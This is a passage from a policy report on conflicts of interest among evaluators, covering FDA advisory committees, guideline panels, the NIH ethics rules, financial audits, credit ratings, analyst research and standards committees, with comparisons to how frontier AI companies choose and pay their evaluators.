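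FDA officials told Congress's audit office that they rely on what advisory committee members declare and don't check other sources, which they consider unreliable or not directly relevant (GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026)). Another agency in the FDA's parent department runs Open Payments, a public database of payments from drug and device companies to doctors.

The FDA's screening excludes few people. For 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers between June 2018 and May 2025, the agency sent 496 invitations, which led to 15 recusals, seven permissions to take part despite the appearance of a conflict, and one waiver. The waiver went to a member with $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms, less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate.

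Waivers used to be more common. In 2007 Congress capped them at a shrinking share of an earlier base rate. The cap was 90% of the base in fiscal 2009 and fell by five percentage points a year to 75% in 2012, according to the text of the law from the Government Publishing Office (GPO). In 2011 the cap was 12.78% of the members taking part, which implies a base of about 16%. But the FDA had so far granted waivers to no more than 5% under the cap, according to the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (2011). The cap was therefore too loose to force anyone out, and the FDA's own stricter policy from 2008 probably mattered more. Congress abolished the cap in 2012, and the waiver rate still stayed below 4% from 2015 to 2024.

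### How members with ties vote

The best-known study of whether these ties matter is *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), by the health policy researcher Genevieve Pham-Kanter. It covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It compares members who had ties to the *sponsor*, the company whose drug was under review, with members who had no ties to any affected firm.

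The results are odds ratios, which are hard to picture, so the last column below converts them into percentages. The conversion assumes that members without ties side with the sponsor 60% of the time, which is an invented figure.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | Share voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (p = 0.48) | 64% |
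| Sponsor only | 1.49 (p = 0.03) | 69% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 (p = 0.005) | 88% |

Members who owned part of the sponsor, or gave paid talks only for it, were also more likely to vote in its favour. Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely than members without ties to favour the sponsor, according to Milbank's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), a press release from the journal that published the study.

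More ties could mean less bias because an adviser to two rivals has something to gain whichever way the vote goes, and can risk annoying one of them. The pattern could also come from how companies choose advisers. A firm may put a doctor on its advisory board because she already believes in its drug, whereas a doctor whom every firm wants to hire may be sought for her eminence.

The contrast is also uncertain. The p-value implies a plausible range of about 0.8 to 1.75 for the odds ratio of members with ties to both sides, which includes the figure for members tied only to the sponsor. So the study gives decent evidence that exclusive ties go with favourable votes, but weak evidence that multiple ties are harmless. Ties to rival companies also balance out only when the companies want different things. If a panel were deciding how strict safety trials should be for the whole industry, all of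 an adviser's clients might want the same answer.

Two earlier, smaller studies found no significant link between ties and votes. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on committee members mixed.

A biased vote can still be correct. Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds “Conflicts of Interest” Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015) describes work by James Cooper and Joseph Golec, who compared votes with outside benchmarks rather than with other members' votes. Committees that included conflicted members did better on this measure when they recommended a drug. If members without ties to the sponsor are too cautious, a colleague who favors the sponsor could improve the result. Pham-Kanter's study can't test this because it measures whether members vote differently,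 not which of them are right.

The evidence is much clearer for people the FDA doesn't screen. Members of the public can speak at committee meetings, and the FDA only encourages them to declare who paid for their trip. Gentilini and colleagues report that speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Conflicts among members seem to have declined after the 2007 law, but those among speakers did not. Patient and consumer representatives on the committees may be another gap. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) argue in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees* that the agency has paid less attention to these representatives' ties to groups that drug companies fund.

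### What changed in 2025

In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees except where the law requires them, as it does on some drug committees.

A larger change followed in September, when the FDA decided to phase out committee meetings on individual drug applications, according to analysts cited in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (2026). The consumer newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills* counted 38 committee meetings in 2024 and 11 between January and early November 2025. In 2025, the FDA also held five meetings of "expert panels", which its officials say are not subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

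GAO did not review those panels, so their members may have had no conflicts. But an agency that can choose when to consult a screened committee can also avoid the screening. The rules have also become harder to see, because in 2019 the FDA withdrew its public guidance on how it judges members' financial conflicts. As of March 2026, it had not replaced that guidance.

### Guideline panels with an unconflicted majority

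Clinical guidelines tell doctors how to treat a disease, so one sentence in them can be worth a great deal to a drug company. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine recommended that the chair of a guideline panel have no conflicts and that members with conflicts be a minority. Panels can therefore still include some of the people who know most about a treatment, even if they have worked with its maker.

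The *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients With Lower Extremity Peripheral Artery Disease* (2016), which covers blocked leg arteries, combined disclosure with recusal. The chair declared no ties. The vice-chair declared ownership interests in two companies and research ties to two others, and did not vote on six listed sections. Readers can see in a table who sat out which votes, which is more than most AI evaluations offer.

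When the Institute issued its standards, few organisations met them, according to Brems, Davis and Clayton (2021), in *Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines*. Conflicts can be common on panels without such rules. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* checked 45 guidelines from Danish medical societies and found that 135 of their 254 authors had conflicts. Conflicted authors were the majority in 24 guidelines, including eight in which every author had a conflict. Only one of the 45 contained a conflict-of-interest statement.

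A rule that most panel members must be free of conflicts depends on accurate declarations. *Secondary Prevention of Cervical Cancer*, a guideline from the American Society of Clinical Oncology, records that most panel members "did not disclose" a conflict, but members may have conflicts they don't disclose. *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors of the American Academy of Ophthalmology Guidelines* (Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues, 2023) compared such statements with Open Payments and found payments to 81 of the 149 doctors who had declared nothing. Some of those payments may have been trivial or irrelevant, but a panel that counted all these doctors as unconflicted could easily have been wrong about its majority.

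An unconflicted majority also protects a panel less than it seems to. On a panel of 15, seven conflicted members who vote together need only one of the other eight to win. An unconflicted chair helps, since the chair influences which questions the panel discusses and for how long.

### The NIH ban

In 2005, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced some of the strictest ethics rules in medicine, after more than a year of investigations into its scientists' consulting deals with industry. The rules included an absolute ban on consulting, as Pallarito describes it in *Ethics rules may hurt NIH staffing*. The final version also made senior employees sell any holdings above $15,000 in a single company that the NIH's work substantially affected, according to *The challenge for NIH ethics policies*.

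Many scientists objected. Ezekiel Emanuel, who then headed bioethics at the NIH's hospital, accepted the need for rules but told Pallarito that these went "way beyond" preventing conflicts. In a 2006 staff survey, 56% of respondents expected the rules to hurt recruitment and 55% expected them to hurt retention, according to the NIH director's *Memorandum on Ethics Survey Results*. Yet 86% said the rules had no effect or a positive one on their own career outlook. Scientists and people who had been forced to give something up were considerably more negative.

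The first personnel figures in the memo showed no change in the rate of resignations or retirements among NIH scientists, despite fears of departures. The agency's deputy director, Raynard Kington, said he and his colleagues would be the first to argue for looser rules if objective evidence of harm appeared, according to California Healthline's *NIH Ethics Rules Affect Retention*.

The ban changed behaviour. By 2008 the share of NIH research faculty who reported any relationship with industry had fallen from 52% to 33%, and the share who consulted from 33% to 8%. Faculty published as many articles a year as before. Even so, 77% of them thought the rules made it harder for the NIH to do its job.

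None of these figures covers people who never applied. A top researcher who stayed at a university to keep her consulting income would not be counted among the resignations, and output per scientist might look the same for years even if the agency had begun to hire from a weaker pool. The evidence makes a mass exodus unlikely, but it does not rule out a slow loss of talent.

### Does exclusion leave too few good experts?

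Regulators and companies often want the same people. *Conflicted scientists* (McComas, Tuite and Sherman, 2005), a survey of 92 members of FDA committees, calls this the "shared pool" dilemma. If the best experts are also the ones industry hires, a strict rule against conflicts of interest would make committees more independent but less knowledgeable.

The FDA commissioned a test of this idea. Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta (2007), in *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees*, scored 124 committee members on their years of experience, years of clinical practice, publications and citations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 32 members with waivers averaged 0.40 and the other 92 averaged 0.31. All else equal, a gap that size corresponds to about 14 more years of experience or 260 more publications. The score measures general eminence, though, not knowledge of the particular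 drug.

Ackerley and colleagues then looked for replacements for 17 members who had received waivers. They found 70 candidates whose expertise broadly matched the average for members with waivers. Without contacting any of the candidates, they judged from published disclosures that many would need waivers too. They concluded that the prospect of conflict-free panels was "speculative", and that such panels would cost more and could delay decisions.

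FDAnews' *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (2007) reported that several public interest groups drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. With 70 candidates for 17 places, the FDA would need only about one in four to be free of conflicts, willing to serve and in the right specialty, but nobody established whether that many were.

The Project On Government Oversight added evidence that there are experts without industry ties. Nearly half of the academics in a survey of 2,914 had no relationship with industry, nor did 44% of the people who worked on a set of heart guidelines. In 2012 the Union of Concerned Scientists nominated more than 60 scientists for vacant seats, according to RAPS's *Group Nominates More Than 60 Scientists to Fill Advisory Committee Vacancies* (2012). This shows that a panel could fill its seats with experts who have no ties, but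 not that they would be as good as experts who do. An FDA spokesperson told MM&M, a trade magazine, that the agency had usually found the experts it needed but had delayed a few meetings to look for more.

The FDA's recruiting effort also matters. In 2008 GAO found that the agency recruited members through official notices, brochures at meetings and word of mouth, including asking current members. GAO suggested that wider outreach might have helped.

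Vacancies on FDA advisory committees are a rough measure of the problem. The trade publication Pink Sheet tracked them around the end of the waiver cap in *Conflict of Interest Reform* and *CDER Advisory Panel Vacancies Remain High As Overall FDA Rates Improve*. The latest figures come from FDA's *Fiscal Year 2024’s Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*.

| Year | Waiver cap in force? | Committee seats vacant | Source |
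|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Yes | 33% | Project On Government Oversight |
| 2011 | Yes | 23% | Project On Government Oversight |
| 2012 | Yes | Up to 24% | Pink Sheet |
| 2013 | No | 14% | Pink Sheet |
| 2023 | No | 21% | FDA |
| 2024 | No | 28% | FDA |

The drop in 2013 does not prove that the cap had kept seats empty. Vacancies had already fallen by ten points while the cap was in force, and by 2024, without the cap, they were higher than in its last year. Slow appointments and people's reluctance to serve could explain much of this. Of 762 people the FDA contacted about meetings in fiscal 2024, 49 did not serve because of potential conflicts and 264 did not serve for other reasons. The count of 49 may be too low, since people who expect to fail the screening may decline to be nominated.

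Exclusion can also remove more expertise in specialties where many of the leading researchers work with companies. In GAO's figures for 17 drug committees, the cancer committee received 26% of the invitations but accounted for 46% of the recusals and 47% of the waivers. Frontier AI is probably closer to cancer medicine than to most of medicine, because few people outside the companies have trained a frontier model.

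### Do authors declare what companies paid them?

Most leading medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose form requires authors to declare all support for the work and other relevant financial ties from the past 36 months. The ICMJE's requirements for journal editors, who decide what to publish, are much less specific, according to *Industry payments to physician journal editors*.

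Journals generally take authors at their word. Open Payments lets outsiders check, and the results vary with what they count:

- *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* looked at papers on bowel-disease drugs. Of 116 authors with relevant payments, 77% disclosed them fully, 10% disclosed some and 13% disclosed none.
- Bovonratwet, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Contemporary Analysis of Inconsistencies Between Physician-reported Disclosures at the AAOS Annual Meeting*, and payment records, found a mismatch for 482 of 1,380 presenters at an orthopaedic conference, or 35%.
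- An earlier study by Tian and colleagues found undisclosed payments of more than $250 behind as many as 92% of the papers in one sample, as *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* recounts.

The last figure is for papers rather than people, which makes it sound far worse than the others. If each author had a one-in-four chance of leaving something out, about 90% of papers with eight authors would contain at least one omission.

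A mismatch doesn't prove that an author hid something, because authors forget meals that companies bought them, disagree about what is relevant and sometimes find errors in the companies' reports, which they can dispute. Still, readers lack the same information whether an omission was honest or deliberate. AI researchers sign similar disclosure statements, but no law requires AI companies to publish what they pay researchers. Anyone who wants to check has to piece the ties together from public records, as the study of social media research did, and will miss most consulting fees and gifts.

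## What do financial audits and credit ratings show about who should choose and pay the checker?

Medicine's rules mostly deal with individual experts who have outside ties. In financial auditing, the conflict is part of the arrangement itself, because a company chooses and pays the firm that checks its accounts. Frontier AI companies also choose their own evaluators and pay some of them.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

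Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work.

A specialist in the Andersen group that advised on hard accounting questions objected to some of Enron's methods. In early 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen took him off Enron's work. Around the same time, senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

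The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was about half a percent of the firm's worldwide revenue. Economists had argued that a large audit firm would never risk its reputation for one client, and for Andersen as a whole the risk was not worth taking. But the Houston partners who worked on Enron depended on that client for their careers. After staff destroyed Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

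Even if Andersen had done no consulting, it would still have had $25 million a year in audit fees to protect. The consulting fees, which many people blamed, may have made things worse.

### When a false pass pays

Suppose an auditor discovers that a client has broken the rules, and must choose between an honest bad report and a false pass. Four quantities matter:

- *q* is the added chance of losing the client after an honest bad report.
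- *V* is the value of the client's future business.
- *p* is the chance that someone catches a false pass.
- *L* is what the auditor loses if caught, including fines, lawsuits and other clients.

The honest report has an expected cost of *qV* and the false pass has an expected cost of *pL*, so the false pass is more profitable when *qV* > *pL*.

Suppose *q* is 0.4, *V* is $500,000, *p* is 0.05 and *L* is $1 million. Honesty then costs the auditor $200,000 on average and a false pass costs $50,000, so the auditor is $150,000 better off giving the false pass. A regulator who changed only one of these quantities would have to push *q* below 0.1, *V* below $125,000, *p* above 0.2 or *L* above $4 million to reverse that. Heavier penalties, a popular answer to scandals, do little while the chance of getting caught is only one in twenty.

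The formula assumes that auditors know the truth and weigh whether to report it, but the experiments described earlier suggest that most bias is sincere. The formula is still useful because clients can reward sincere optimists just as they reward liars. If companies drop auditors who give unfavorable reports, the audit firms that grow will be those whose honest opinions tend to please clients.

### The American answer

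Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Each of its main rules on auditors weakens a different part of the incentive, and some proposals for AI audits copy these rules.

| Rule | What it requires | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Barred services | Auditors may not keep a client's books, design its financial computer systems, run its internal audit or sell it several other services. They may do its tax work if the audit committee agrees. | Lowers *V* |
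| Partner rotation | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave an audit after five years. | Lowers *V* for those partners, and raises *p* because a successor will see their work |
| One-year hiring bar | A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top finance officers worked on that audit for the firm in the year before it began. | Makes a job with the client less valuable |
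| Audit-committee control | Independent directors, not managers, appoint, pay and oversee the auditor. | Lowers *q* |
| Inspection | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audits and can punish firms. | Raises *p* and *L* |

The company still pays its auditor, and its directors still choose the auditor. Congress did not require companies to change audit firms periodically, whereas the European Union now generally requires a change after ten years.

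The Board, by contrast, gets its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, set at a total of $306 million for 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). If the Board criticises a company's auditor, the company must still pay its share.

### Which parts raised audit quality?

The evidence is strongest for inspecting auditors. Some countries refused to let the Board inspect local firms that audit companies listed in the United States. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with auditors that the Board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Inspections also reached different audits at different times. Using these differences in timing, Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett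 found in 2020 that investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor came under inspection, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

The case for the consulting ban is weak. In 2004, William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz examined fees from before the ban and found no consistent link between buying systems design or internal audit services from an auditor and later correcting the accounts. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business. But the study could count only errors that came to light, and a compromised auditor might leave more errors hidden.

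Results on partner rotation are mixed. In China, Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) found that auditors demanded more corrections to draft accounts in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first, as one would expect if partners are more careful when a successor will soon review their work. Gipper, Leuz and Luzi Hail (2021) found little sign in the Board's own data on American audits that rotation improved quality.

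The effects of the hiring bar and audit-committee control are harder to judge, because both reached almost all listed companies at about the same time, leaving few unaffected companies for comparison. Managers seem to have kept some influence over the choice of auditor. Dan Dhaliwal and colleagues found in 2015 that companies still tended to choose audit firms where their executives used to work.

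### The Board in 2026

The Board, the inspector with the best record, is now in political trouble. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed that provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets and oversees the Board, then replaced all but one of its members. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that the Board's membership has changed under new administrations before. The budget has also shrunk. Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, supported cutting it by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, as a step towards refocusing the Board on its core mission. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports a further cut.

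The Board must inspect audit firms every year if they have 100 or more listed clients, and at least once every three years if they have fewer. Its most closely watched figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion. For the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the share was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%.

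CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that the latest drop in inspectors' findings against the Big Four happened by chance at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved, as they had the year before, but the post raises the suspicion, which it admits is speculation, that the PCAOB or the SEC removed some of the findings. The PCAOB dated all four reports the same day in 2025, but in 2026 the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, with EY's last. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and his chief of staff both used to work at EY, and the post suggests that Congress ask whether former Big Four staff recused themselves from their old firms' reports. There is no public evidence that either man interfered. The law keeps draft findings confidential, so the PCAOB might be unable to clear up the matter even if the explanation is innocent.

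If the suspicion is right, *p* has fallen without any change in the audit rules. Lenient inspections could also appear to justify cutting the inspectorate's budget and staff. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a board member asked whether lower deficiency rates shouldn't lead to a smaller budget and staff, since higher rates had justified increases. That is reasonable if audits have improved, but deficiency rates would also fall if inspectors overlooked more problems.

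Other plans would rely more on the audit firms. Logothetis wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to find risky clients, which he said could allow more inspections, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). That would also give firms some influence over what inspectors examine. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reported that in June the Board proposed dropping a rule that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls. The Board also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

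### The Gujarat experiment

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when a company neither chooses nor pays its auditor.

Researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a 1996 court order made high-risk plants hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. The regulator could already strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid 24,000 rupees (about $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors were probably not taking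 all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. It left 240 under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced *back-checks*, in which they repeated 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
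4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked plants under the old system to compare reports with actual conditions in both groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
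| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as meeting the limit for particles, but 59% of the back-check readings were above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants in the new system, so better auditors joining it can't explain the result.

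Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the effect comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

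The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. They probably did so because the regulator acted against severe violations far more often. It ordered or threatened closure, or cut off utilities, in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants changed what they did in response to honest reports mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

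Each part of the package affects the formula differently.

| Change | Effect on the incentive to give a false pass |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | *q* falls to almost zero, because the plant cannot dismiss its auditor |
| Central payment | *V* no longer depends on the plant; the higher fee also raises *L*, because a dishonest auditor has better-paid work to lose |
| Back-checks | *p* rises |
| Accuracy pay | *L* rises by up to 17,500 rupees an audit |

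The invented figures from earlier show why nobody can tell which change led to honest reports. Cutting *q* from 0.4 to 0.04 would reduce the cost of honesty to $20,000, below the $50,000 expected cost of a false pass. Raising *p* from 0.05 to 0.25 would instead raise the expected cost of a false pass to $250,000, above the original $200,000 cost of honesty. Either change alone would be enough to produce an honest report, and an auditor who experienced both would file the same report.

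Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and some of the changes might not work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win business even with back-checks. Randomly assigned auditors could skip the readings or accept a bribe if nobody back-checked their work. The evidence on paying auditors for accuracy is weaker because that pay began a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy pay began, but something else might have changed at the same time.

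The researchers tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300 a plant and the costs at $1,300. Two years may be too short to show whether auditors and back-checkers would eventually collude. Pollution is also unusually easy to check, because a second person can take the same reading a week later. A financial auditor who judges whether a bank's loans will be repaid may not be proved wrong for years, and may need more than one year to understand the bank.

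### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. *SEC Report on Credit Rating Agencies* (Hamilton, 2011) describes two ways to fund them: *issuer-pay*, in which the borrower pays for its own rating, and *subscriber-pay*, in which investors pay to see ratings. The three largest agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, mainly use issuer-pay.

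Bond ratings from the 1970s show that it matters who pays the rater. Early in the decade, Moody's charged companies for ratings while S&P still charged investors. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found in 2012 that S&P had rated the same bonds lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match Moody's, and the increases were in bonds that were expected to bring higher fees or had weaker credit. Duflo and colleagues cite a later comparison by Günter Strobl and Han Xia, in which the gap between an issuer-paid agency's ratings and an investor-paid agency's was larger where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

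Letting issuers choose their rater causes problems even when payment doesn't influence the ratings. In *rating shopping*, an issuer gets preliminary opinions from several agencies and publishes only the most favorable one. Suppose three honest agencies each have an independent 20% chance of rating a bond too high. The chance that at least one does so is about 49%, so an issuer that consults all three can get an inflated rating almost half the time.

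Both problems were severe in the mortgage securities that banks sold before the 2008 financial crisis. A few banks arranged most of the deals, so each bank's business was worth a lot to a rating agency. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official inquiry into the crisis. The housing crash would have proved some honest raters wrong too. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the agencies to agree to charge for their initial reviews, so that an agency would earn something even if the bank chose a different one.

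In May 2010 the Senate voted for a much bigger change, proposed by Senator Al Franken. A new board would have chosen which rating agency gave each complex security its first rating. The final Dodd-Frank Act softened this proposal. Under the U.S. Code, the SEC had to study the idea and then adopt the Senate's system unless it decided that an alternative would better serve the public and investors.

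The SEC's December 2012 study, summarised by the law firm Orrick, compared assignment with new ways of paying agencies and with changes to an existing programme that gives other agencies the data they need to rate a security uninvited. The study warned that issuers could still shop for extra ratings and that some agencies might not take part. These are real weaknesses, but investors would at least have seen one rating that the issuer had not chosen, and a large gap between it and the others would have been a useful warning. The study recommended a public discussion, which took place in 2013, but the SEC never set up the assignment system.

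In August 2014 the SEC adopted conflict-of-interest rules for credit rating agencies by three votes to two, according to the law firm Chapman. The rules bar sales and marketing staff from working on ratings and require agencies to publish more about their methods (Federal Financial Analytics, 2014). Agencies must also conduct *look-back reviews* when an analyst leaves to work for a company they rated. If the hope of a job influenced the rating, the agency must revise it and publicly give that as the reason, the trade publication CFO reported. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that analysts did tend to inflate ratings of their future employers before they moved. However, the agency reviews its own analyst's work and would be embarrassed to admit that a rating was tainted.

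These rules keep salespeople away from analysts, but the issuer still chooses and pays the agency. Even without that contact, analysts can work out which clients the agency depends on for revenue.

### Stock analysts and investment bankers

Investment banks publish research advising investors which shares to buy. They also earn large fees by helping the companies they cover sell shares. During the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, analysts at several banks praised companies whose business their banking colleagues wanted. Much of the pressure came from another part of the analysts' own firms, much as Andersen's consulting business could affect its auditors. But regulators also accused several banks of making or receiving undisclosed payments for research.

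In 2003 regulators reached a settlement with ten banks, and two more joined in 2004. *US SEC backs off its part in a 2003 conflict-of-interest settlement* (Roland, 2025) gives its size as $875 million, excluding money for independent research and investor education. The banks had to separate analysts from bankers, stop linking analysts' pay to banking business and have a chaperone present when the two groups talked. They also had to give customers research from outside firms for five years. An independent consultant chose those firms for each bank, so the bank paid for the research without choosing who wrote it.

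Ohad Kadan and colleagues found in 2009 that favourable recommendations became rarer after the settlement and related rule changes. Analysts whose banks worked for a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, though they were still reluctant to tell investors to sell. Recommendations also became less informative overall. It is hard to tell how much of the general fall in optimism was due to the new rules, because the dot-com crash also gave analysts reasons to be more pessimistic.

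In a better comparison, published in 2017, Shane Corwin, Stephannie Larocque and Mike Stegemoller found that bias towards banking clients fell substantially at banks covered by the settlement but persisted at other large banks, which had to follow only the general industry rules. The settlement's stricter separation, its penalties, or the attention that came with them seems to have reduced bias more than the general rules did.

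In December 2025 the SEC agreed to end the settlement's remaining restrictions, and a court approved. Uyeda (2025), in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement*, called them outdated and costly. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in *The Wall Street Journal*, mainly to the loss of the chaperones. Cook, in *Time to Move On*, replied that the settlement was always meant to be replaced by general rules, which cover more than 250 other firms. Those rules still bar bankers from supervising analysts, influencing their pay or reviewing draft research. Cook added that the chaperones had not prevented misconduct in 2014, when analysts at banks inside and outside the settlement improperly sought business from the same company.

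Cook runs FINRA, the industry body that wrote the replacement rules, and has an interest in defending them. His example shows that the settlement sometimes failed, but the 2017 study suggests that it worked better than the general rules of its time. FINRA has since strengthened those rules, and with the settlement gone, no group of banks will be under stricter terms for comparison.

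## How do standards and certification bodies guard against control by one interest?

In product safety, as in financial auditing, one body writes the rules and another checks whether they are met. A committee might write a standard for how hot a kettle's handle may get, and a certification body then tests kettles against it. Kettle makers would like to influence both the standard and the certification decision. Standards committees let them join but limit their number of seats, and certification bodies must exclude them from the decision.

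### Balance on the committees that write standards

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) approves standards that other organisations write, if their procedures meet its requirements, which include balance between interests. Each committee sorts its voting members into interest categories. For example, an ANSI notice about a proposed standard for handling emergency calls lists users, producers and general interest. No category should have more than a third of the members on a committee for a safety standard, or a majority on a committee for any other standard.

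A committee of 15 with six producers, five users and four members with a general interest could write a standard for paper sizes, but not one for kettle safety, where no category can hold more than five seats. With only three categories, a one-third limit forces an exactly equal split, so some bodies use more categories. The National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the main US electrical code, has nine, including insurers, labour and enforcing authorities. ANSI's limits are less strict than they appear, because a committee that exceeds them mainly has to try to recruit from the underrepresented groups.

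ANSI also regulates how committees decide. Consensus requires more than a simple majority but does not require unanimity, and the committee must consider every objection and try to resolve it. The public can comment on drafts. People whose objections fail can appeal, but ANSI reviews only whether the committee followed its procedures, not the quality of the standard.

Companies have found ways around such rules. In 1980 the fire association's members voted on whether the electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the piping that protects wires, in more buildings. An expert panel had already approved the change. Makers of steel conduit and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it, and the change lost by 394 votes to 390. The association rejected an appeal because nobody had broken its rules. The plastic-conduit maker sued under competition law and won,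 and the Supreme Court upheld the result in 1988. The panel's balance did not prevent this because anyone who joined the association could vote on the final decision.

Standards bodies rarely exclude interested companies, because those companies know how their products fail and what a new requirement would cost. Most standards are also voluntary, so manufacturers might not use one they had no part in developing. Committee members often speak openly for an interest, like the representatives on expert panels described earlier.

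Balance works only if people in different categories want different things and everybody knows who belongs to which category. The AEF-1 standard would probably fail ANSI's balance test because it came from a forum of AI evaluators.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards?

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, but leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them. Once the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that companies following it meet the legal requirements it covers (a *presumption of conformity*).

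JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added a few from other online sources. Of the 143 people it found, 55% worked for corporations (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society.

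The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200, so the count missed over a quarter of them. Consultants, unlike civil servants, can win business by advertising their committee work. That is a reason to suspect a bias in who mentions the committee online, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw none.

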